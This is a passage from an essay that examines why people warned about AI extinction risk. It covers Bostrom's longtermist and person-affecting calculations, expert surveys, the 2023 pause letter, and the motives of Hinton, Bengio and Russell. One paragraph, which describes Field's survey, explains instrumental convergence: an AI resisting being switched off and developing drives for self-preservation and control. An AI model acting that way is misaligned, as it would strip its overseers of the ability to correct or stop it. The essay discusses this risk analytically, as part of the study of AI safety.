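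He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Very advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion lives per second.

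On this argument, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than reaching the stars sooner, even though arriving one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. This is because extinction loses all future years, while a delay loses only the years it lasts. Suppose that civilisation could last for a billion years, with equally many good lives in every year. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth, which is ten million times as much. As galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He argued that standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

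He argued that many other people should agree, including those who value friendship or noble character as well as happiness. They need only think that a good life doesn't lose value because many others exist or because it comes later. He added that the conclusion can still hold if later lives are discounted somewhat, though the figure of ten million years can't. If each year's lives count 1% less than those of the year before, a year's delay loses about 1% of the total value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about a year.

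People outside philosophy soon took up the paper. Peter (2007), who describes himself as a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator, recommended it in a blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, which he filed under artificial intelligence. Bostrom had used "waste" to mean the loss from delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss from extinction.

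The 2003 paper hardly mentions AI. Bostrom fully connected AI to the long-run future in *Superintelligence*. In its last sentence, he calls reducing existential risk and making good use of everything humanity could one day reach in space "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. But a reader can be alarmed by the book without accepting this claim. In the same chapter, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, which is frightening even if few people would have lived afterwards.

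Bostrom had been making the argument in public for twelve years when he presented it to effective altruists in San Francisco in August 2015, a few months before OpenAI was founded. EA Global (2015) published the talk as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes*.

### What the premise adds

A simple example can show how much depends on counting future people. Suppose superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, which number about 60 million a year among eight billion people. Suppose also that it might kill everyone, and that another year of safety research would make this less likely. How much would that research have to reduce the risk to justify the year's delay?

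If only living people count, a one-year delay means 60 million deaths, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an average of 80 million of the eight billion people alive. The delay is therefore justified if it reduces the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. Under Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, a reduction of one percentage point justifies a delay of ten million years, so a one-year delay needs to reduce the risk by only one part in a billion, a threshold 7.5 million times lower.

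| Total reduction in extinction risk | Longest delay worth accepting if only living people count | Longest delay on Bostrom's 2003 trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | About 7 weeks | 1 million years |
| 1 percentage point | About 16 months | 10 million years |
| 5 percentage points | About 6 years and 8 months | 50 million years |

The figures for living people rest on strong assumptions. One is that superintelligence would prevent every ordinary death. If it prevented only half, the threshold would fall to about 0.38 percentage points. The figures also count every death equally, regardless of age, and assume that the population stays the same, that the delay doesn't make war or any other danger more likely, and that the risk remaining after the delay is small. If a 50% risk remained, half of the people who died while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway, which would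 also halve the threshold.

So the premise greatly affects how long people should be willing to wait, but it has little effect on whether a 10% risk deserves a warning. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, as many as ordinary causes produce in thirteen years. Giving a talk or writing an article takes very little effort by comparison, and is clearly worth doing even without a theory about unborn people.

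The two views differ about warnings only when the risk is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an average loss of 8,000 living people, about as many as die every 70 minutes. Someone who counts only the living might reasonably work on malaria instead, while for someone who counts a quadrillion future people, the average loss would be a billion lives. But most of the early warners weren't talking about tiny risks. Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all thought that superhuman machines would probably arrive and that the outcome was in serious doubt, so concern for the living would have been enough reason to warn people.

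Willingness to wait for superintelligence is also weaker evidence of longtermism when a person expects little from it, because they lose little by postponing it. Joy wanted people to give up some research altogether, but he didn't share Kurzweil's hopes, so this may not have been a sacrifice for posterity. Wanting to wait for centuries would be stronger evidence in someone who expected the technology to cure ageing and thought the risk modest.

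### When only the living count

Bostrom (2026) has since done the calculation for living people in much more detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he sets aside future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as others had, because 170,000 people already die every day.

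His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with it, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that the machine kills everyone is *x*, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

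Waiting becomes an option in his next model. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all.

Suppose the risk today is 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait about nine years. If research removes half of it each year, it is best to wait just under four years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1% of it each year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

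With a risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula again favours launching immediately. But this result depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year regardless of age, which gives them 40 more years on average. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population per year, because most people alive now are still fairly young. The actual rate is the better guide for short delays, and with it the same formula gives a wait of between four and five years. His assumption therefore makes launching immediately look considerably better than it is, even by the standard he chose.

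Several refinements change the answer without reversing it. Caring less about later years of life and being reluctant to gamble usually favour waiting longer. A large improvement in the quality of life favours going sooner, and so does giving priority to the worst off, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he tends to favour building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He says none of this implies a particular policy by itself, since a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

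In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's argument for haste. He accuses Bostrom of setting up an excuse, since Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and can always say that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström also complains that the calculation is about people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom never discusses.

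The objection about preferences is the most damaging, because it applies even if only living people count. Häggström is himself a living person who wants humanity to continue after his death. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want a quick cure for their grandparents. The wish for future generations to exist doesn't cancel out this way. Anyone who gave it much weight would accept a longer delay than Bostrom's models suggest, even without believing that unborn people have any claim on us.

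Häggström's position is more complicated than a defence of longtermist arithmetic, which had worried him ten years earlier. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom had claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He assumed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. A millionth of one percent of that is 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

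In the 2026 paper Bostrom chose to explore the person-affecting stance at length, but that doesn't mean he never cared about the long-run future or has stopped caring. He has since said that he wouldn't argue that this stance is the correct one. He had already pointed out in *Astronomical Waste*, and repeated in *Superintelligence*, that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because living people have to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. When he included future people, he had argued that safety should always take priority over speed, but when he leaves them out he often recommends a delay of a few years or none.

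### Whether a warning needs longtermism

In April 2022, effective altruists were increasingly presenting AI safety as a longtermist cause. Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) that this was unnecessary. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. If that was right, he wrote, AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and it made little sense to begin by asking people how much they valued their descendants in the year 30,000.

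Alexander also doubted that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would often choose differently. To find a case in which they would, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only people alive today would be indifferent. A longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. But he pointed out that nobody ever gets the chance to end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

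The strongest evidence for Alexander's position comes from ordinary government economics. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one such disaster, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If a disaster would kill five billion out of nine billion people, as they assume, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

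Shulman and Thornley also object that a government that took the longtermist argument seriously would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. Both men have longtermist connections, since Shulman has advised the foundation Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so they had no obvious interest in making longtermism look dispensable. Despite this objection, they suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for things such as refuges, which would help civilisation to recover after a catastrophe but wouldn't do much for most people now alive.

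The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of output every year, depending on how effective the spending is. Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets out a fuller model, and most versions of it justify spending at least 1% of output even if future generations are given no value. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the basic conclusion seemingly incontrovertible, given the forecasts that Jones uses. The forecasts are the weak point, because if the true risk is a thousandth of what experts say, the amount worth spending is also a thousandth as large.

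These calculations show that someone could have warned about AI without being a longtermist, but not that anybody did. A person who accepts both reasons may have acted on either, and other reasons fit neither category. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord argued that wiping out humanity would betray the past as well as the future, by ending a project that a hundred billion people had built and handed on. Good's phrase "the survival of man" could express that attitude as well as it could express concern for the number of future lives.

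In a reply below the post, MacAskill agreed with Alexander that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought people should promote the goals they really have, not just whatever currently serves those goals. If campaigners for animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, for example, people may switch from beef to chicken, and more animals will suffer.

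He gave several examples of how the same thing could happen with AI. If progress slowed and the danger seemed less immediate, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would leave. They might also neglect futures in which everyone survives but AI locks in bad values. And if they learned how much an aligned superintelligence could do for them personally, perhaps even making them immortal, they might decide the risk was worth taking and try to speed AI up.

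In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considered only the interests of living people and arrived at many of the recommendations that MacAskill had feared. So Alexander seems to be right that people don't need longtermism to warn about AI, but MacAskill is right that longtermism affects what they want done about the risks.

Their exchange also makes public statements harder to use as evidence of motive. Alexander said that philosophers whose real motive is longtermist should say so, but he preferred to talk to everyone else about the danger to their own lives. A longtermist who followed this advice would sound like someone afraid for their family. If a warning published since about 2022 doesn't mention future generations, that is therefore only weak evidence that the writer wasn't motivated by concern for them. The same omission is stronger evidence in a text from the 1960s or 1990s, when nobody was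 giving such advice.

### What effective altruists and alignment researchers believe

Critics often assume that people who work on AI risk are longtermists. In spring 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the researchers' answers, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both groups. AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on two websites popular with these groups and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response, so neither sample was random.

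About 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards such causes had been positive, and about 35% disagreed. They overestimated support for both statements, expecting over 40% of effective altruists to agree with each. They rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare, though most considered it at least somewhat promising.

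Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs large surveys of the movement, disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists are lukewarm about longtermism. In its data, the community as a whole ranked global poverty only slightly above AI risk. The most involved people put AI risk and biosecurity first, as did the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations. When it asked whether effects on "the very long-term future" are the most important consideration in doing good, more people agreed than disagreed, and the answers formed two clusters. Rethink Priorities concluded that the movement was divided rather than lukewarm.

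Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. A cause can be promising without deserving the most money, and someone who favours longtermist causes may have no opinion on whether the whole movement should have shifted towards them. AE Studio replied that the answers to its survey were concentrated around the middle rather than split into two groups, and that its respondents were all quite involved in the movement. Rethink Priorities is the better guide to the views of people in the movement because it used larger samples and asked a more direct question. But even in its results, many active effective altruists reject the strong version of longtermism.

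The survey's published results on longtermism cover only effective altruists, so they don't show how many alignment researchers are longtermists. The nearest evidence is that over 70% of the two groups combined showed very little preference for a smaller sum of money soon over a larger one later. But this measures patience, and a patient person may still care only about people now alive. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but this doesn't show whether they are longtermists either. Most of them didn't think alignment research was on course to succeed in time, and if the risk is high enough, even Bostrom's calculation for living people favours waiting.

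Rethink Priorities uses "longtermist" and "neartermist" as shorthand for groups of causes, and says that people may choose between them for reasons other than longtermism, such as how they feel about different kinds of evidence. Someone who insists on randomised trials will prefer malaria nets to AI safety, however much they value the long-run future.

### Who had this motive

The evidence for this motive is strongest for Bostrom. He used the value of the future as a reason in 2002, and made it his main argument in 2003, 2013, 2014 and 2015. His broad definition of existential risk also suggests this concern. Still, his motive is somewhat uncertain. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold, and he has defended his papers on both sides in roughly those terms. *Astronomical Waste* tells utilitarians what to do without saying that Bostrom is one. He had also been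 writing about superintelligence since at least 1998, five years before that paper, so his interest in the subject may have come first and the moral argument may have kept him working on it.

Some funders have openly stated a concern for the long-run future. The Long-Term Future Fund is named for it, and the FTX Future Fund said that it supported projects "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". Both funds date from after 2015, so they help to explain who paid for later work on AI risk but not why people first gave warnings about it.

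Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He had long dreamed of a galactic future, but his account of how he changed his mind is about people who were alive at the time. His hopes for the future and his fear for the living both gave him reason to warn about AI, and he seems to have felt both strongly.

The idea that longtermism motivated the other early warners is mostly a guess. Omohundro's argument about how AI systems would behave doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. Russell and Hawking's remark about the last great event in human history concerns the long run but doesn't mention the number of future lives. Musk called MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, but that was eight years after his warning.

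Critics sometimes guess that everyone who fears extinction is moved by concern for the long-run future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp explain the priority given to AI extinction by a calculation in which even a 1% chance, multiplied by almost endless future generations, outweighs everything in the present. This fairly describes strong longtermism, but they offer no evidence that this reasoning led particular people to speak. A 1% chance is also alarming without counting future generations, since it amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among people now alive. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about false precision is stronger. Nobody could tell whether a year of safety research had reduced the risk of extinction by one part in a billion, which is all that Bostrom's 2003 trade would require.

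## Fear for people now alive

The simplest explanation for the early warnings is that people were afraid for themselves, their children or their contemporaries. An AI that destroyed the vast future Bostrom wrote about would also kill everyone alive at the time. People therefore had a personal reason to be afraid if they expected dangerous machines in thirty years, when their children could still be alive, but not if they expected them in a thousand.

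People with this motive should therefore speak up once they expect the danger within a few decades. They should also worry about harms much smaller than extinction, such as unemployment and fraud. But concern for the living can also be a reason to keep quiet, because AI might cure their diseases.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 came too late to be an early warning, but it is one of the few warnings whose signatories have been interviewed about their reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks, wrote the letter and asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed in under two months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the first signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*, a student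 paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, 143 people in total. Of these, 37 gave an interview or written answers, and the students report speaking personally with 21. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

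Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had really expected one. Many also had a low opinion of the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. The institute had written the letter because it believed that AI might threaten humankind, but a large majority of these signatories did not foresee the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter described.

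The people who signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development mostly wanted to draw attention to the risks. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy for the pause to fail if the letter made the public pay attention to the risks.

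Their fears were largely about people alive in 2023. Benjamin Rosman, a South African professor of computer science, worried about criminals who clone a person's voice from a short recording and pretend to have kidnapped them. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons. Winfield was angry about how companies treat the badly paid workers who screen violent posts. Most interviewees mentioned jobs, and some were afraid for themselves. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student who writes and does mathematics, felt "vaguely threatened".

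A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build the technology. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), had concerns closest to those of the early warners. He cited Wiener on machines that give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

Fear for living people motivated many of these signatories, but they seldom signed because they feared AI would kill everyone. Koppel remarked that the letter was meant to bring in as many people as possible on some common ground, and a text written that way will attract people with very different reasons. The 50,000 signatures therefore don't show that all the signatories feared extinction, let alone that they were longtermists.

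It is hard to say how different, because the sample is small and skewed. Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and note that they left out people who shared the letter's caution but disliked its solution or reasoning. One person they quote, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. The interviewees also read and approved what the paper said about them, which makes misquotation unlikely but let them improve on the reasons they had first given.

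The share of people who feared extinction depends heavily on the 106 who never replied. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 of the 37 contributors feared it. The share among all 143 people would be 5% if none of the 106 did and 79% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range.

We can infer just as little from a missing signature. Yudkowsky, who feared extinction more than almost anyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he quoted an email from his partner about a girl called Nina, who had just lost a baby tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking that a child won't get to grow up. Hinton didn't sign either, because he didn't want to criticise the companies in public while he worked for one.

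### How many researchers are worried

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who never sign anything. Katja Grace has led four large ones for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In 2016, she and her colleagues contacted researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and about 21% took part. The survey asked about the long-run effects of machines that could outperform people at every task. The median estimates were a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (the survey's example was human extinction) and a 20% chance of an "extremely good" one.

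AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was much bigger, with responses from 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%). One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

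AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, gives a median of at least 10% for this kind of outcome. The apparent doubling in a year may overstate the real change, because AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different ways in 2023, and one of them had already produced a median of 10%.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions and to its links with effective altruism. If mainly worried people had replied, the results would not represent researchers in general. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. Differences in wording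 and the two years of progress in between might explain some of this gap.

Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, which should have attracted people with no interest in extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions put them off. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who wrote up the survey for a journal, found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were among the exceptions. They were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

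Grace's most useful check compares respondents by how much they had already thought about the subject. Only 10.3% described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and most people who work on AI safety would presumably be among them. Researchers who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't have produced the result, and neither can committed longtermists, unless many of them had thought little about the subject.

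But researchers can put a probability of catastrophe on a survey form without being afraid of it. Somebody who can't remember ever having thought about superhuman machines hasn't been worrying about them. Grace also discusses the possibility that people who aren't used to probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. The answers of the uninterested show that few researchers rule out catastrophe, but they don't show that many are worried enough to act.

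Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives a better idea of why people give such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%), two thirds of them from academics. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those people were probably expressing a professional norm, as one might say that airline pilots should think about crashes, rather than describing their own fear.

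Many of Field's respondents had also never studied the main arguments. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine that has to fetch coffee and a machine that has to prove theorems will both do better if nobody switches them off, so either might resist being switched off although no one gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro's paper of 2008 rests on this idea. Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew no more than the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is too strong.)

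Even so, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least one respondent in seven must therefore have accepted the idea while barely knowing the term. This fits with the history, since Wiener and Good worried about uncontrollable machines long before there was a literature on them. People who knew the concept were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −.23). Reading about AI safety may have worried them, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

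Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random to see whether it would change their opinions. Two of the texts, Joy's article from 2000 and a 2014 essay by Russell, were early warnings. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people reached the last part of the experiment, so it would have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that reading a few pages by someone who fears AI is not usually enough to make experts afraid.

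More recent evidence suggests wider unease but doesn't establish the reasons for it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether AI could improve itself explosively, though many considered automated AI research the most urgent risk in the field. A researcher might want to slow down out of concern for the long-run future, fear for their children, or reluctance to release a product they don't understand.

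### What changed the minds of Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Individual accounts reveal more about motives than percentages do, although people can be wrong about their own. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have all publicly explained their concern, and none of them built a career in effective altruism or transhumanism.

Hinton's explanation is partly technical. He told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023, after leaving Google, that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed this would improve them. Then he noticed that the largest language models contained far more knowledge than any person has, though they had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He concluded that their way of learning might be better than ours. Copies of one model can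 also learn different things at the same time and immediately share what they learn, which people can't do.

This led Hinton, who had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, to think they might come in 5 to 20. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%. When Hinton talks about who would suffer, he talks about people he knows. In a 2025 interview he said that at 77 he would be all right, but that he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, his younger friends, and his nephews and nieces and their children.

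Bengio signed the pause letter and gave his reasons in a blog post that August. He had known the argument for years, from students and from a book by Russell, without taking it to heart. He suspected that he had avoided thinking about it because he wanted to feel good about his own research. ChatGPT made him think that human-level AI might be much closer than he had believed. In later talks and interviews he has said that he thought of his children, and of a grandson who might not have a life in twenty years. Alexander quotes him as having "regretted his life's work", but Bengio put it more mildly to the BBC in May 2023, when he said that you could say he felt lost.

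Parents and grandparents often mention their families to interviewers, and a sympathetic motive is easier to offer than an abstract one. Bengio's account is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering. He in effect admits that he ignored a danger because it was inconvenient. Hinton's timing also lends his account some credibility, since he spoke out soon after he came to believe that the danger would arrive during his children's working lives rather than in the distant future.

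Other researchers' forecasts moved in the same direction. AI Impacts found that in the fourteen months before October 2023, the expected arrival of human-level performance came forward by one to five decades, depending on the question. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. To the typical researcher, the danger seemed closer but no more likely, a change that should matter most to somebody concerned with people now alive. A longtermist would have cared about a 5% risk of extinction whichever century it fell in, although a closer date makes a warning more urgent for them too, since it leaves less time to prevent extinction.

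Russell is the only one of the three who clearly belongs among the early warners. In 1995, in the first edition of their textbook, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the 2014 essay that Field used, is about a problem in optimisation. If a machine maximises something that depends on only some of the things people care about, it will often push the others to extreme values. An example would be a system told to cut a hospital's waiting times but given no instruction about the quality of care. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

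This argument doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He also imagines an alien civilisation emailing to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity answering with an out-of-office message. Many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see either event. He also considers what machines should do about people who don't exist yet, but he treats this as a puzzle for machine ethics and not as his reason for concern.

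Russell recalls saying at a meeting in Davos in January 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. The meeting's rules were meant to keep his name out of the press, but a newspaper published the remark within two hours, illustrated with killer robots. He mentioned his children to indicate a timescale and didn't say he feared for them. But he believed, privately as well as in public, that people he loved would probably live to see it. He has also compared AI safety with civil engineering, where nobody has a separate name for building bridges that don't fall down. His statements suggest professional responsibility as a motive at least as strongly as they suggest fear.

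By 2026 the dates in new warnings were so near that the warnings hardly mentioned distant generations. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Coxon, the researcher in that title, was 27. Coxon's resignation message, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), describes people at AI companies who believe that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone of Coxon's age who believes this has an obvious personal reason to say so, since they would be in their early thirties at the time.

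### Experts who worried and said nothing

Before 2015 the danger seemed further away, but still close enough to affect people already alive. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including some of the most cited AI researchers. They conclude in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that experts thought AI would probably match overall human ability by 2040 to 2050, and gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. A child born in 2013 would be 37 in 2050 and 67 in 2080, so a parent who accepted these forecasts could fear for that child without any concern for the long-run future.

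On average, the respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe, while the highly cited researchers among them gave 8%. Some of the others came from conferences on the theory or the future of AI, which tend to attract people who take superintelligence seriously, so 8% is probably closer to what the field thought.

The best-known early warners mostly expected superhuman machines sooner than this. Vinge thought they would arrive by 2030, Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they might well come in the first third of the new century, and in 2011 Legg put even odds on human-level AI by 2028. One would expect such early dates from people who were afraid for those then alive, but also from technological enthusiasts, who had their own reasons to hope the machines would come soon, and several of these men were both. Hawking was 72 and seriously ill when he gave his warnings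 in 2014, so he can hardly have been afraid for himself, though he may have feared for his children and grandchildren.

Fear for people now alive does not seem to have been enough to make experts speak, since far more of them would have done so. In the 2016 survey, a few months after the cutoff for early warnings, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but only a handful had ever said anything like it in public. The rest presumably loved their children as much as Russell and Bengio did. Some must have thought the machines were too far off to worry about, as 42% of Field's respondents still did when ChatGPT was already in wide use. Others may have thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger. The median researcher in 2016 considered an extremely good outcome four times as likely as an extremely bad one, and a 5% risk is well worth taking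 for a cure for ageing by the simplest of Bostrom's calculations for living people.

Hinton was worried about AI before he began warning the public about it. At a meeting in London in 2015, which *The New Yorker* described that November, he told Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He also said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When somebody asked why he was doing the research, he replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

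## Careers, funding and reputation

By his own account, Hinton carried on with his research in 2015 because it was too rewarding to give up. Giving warnings can also be rewarding, and somebody might do it because a charity pays them to study the danger, because grant-makers favour proposals to study it, or because it makes them important. They needn't be lying, since people whose salary depends on a problem have a reason to keep finding it serious and may not notice that this affects their judgement.

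If people gave the early warnings for money, there should have been money available when they began, and they should have lost interest when it ran out. It is harder to tell when reputation could have become a motive, since the admiration of a few people may be enough. Concern for reputation can also encourage or discourage a warning, because the same warning can impress one group and make a person look foolish to another.

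### What the work paid

In 2000 the Singularity Institute was the only organisation that would pay someone to work on the dangers of AI, and at first it paid Yudkowsky to speed up AI development. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Brian and Sabine Atkins as his co-founders. When the institute gained charitable status, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it would accept donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal.

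Few people were giving money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2004. Emerson (2004), in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, asked major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. One person had pledged $2,000. The bulletin also thanked everyone who had given in March and April, when donations totaled about $9,000. Edwin Evans had given $7,000 of that and another donor $1,200. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each.

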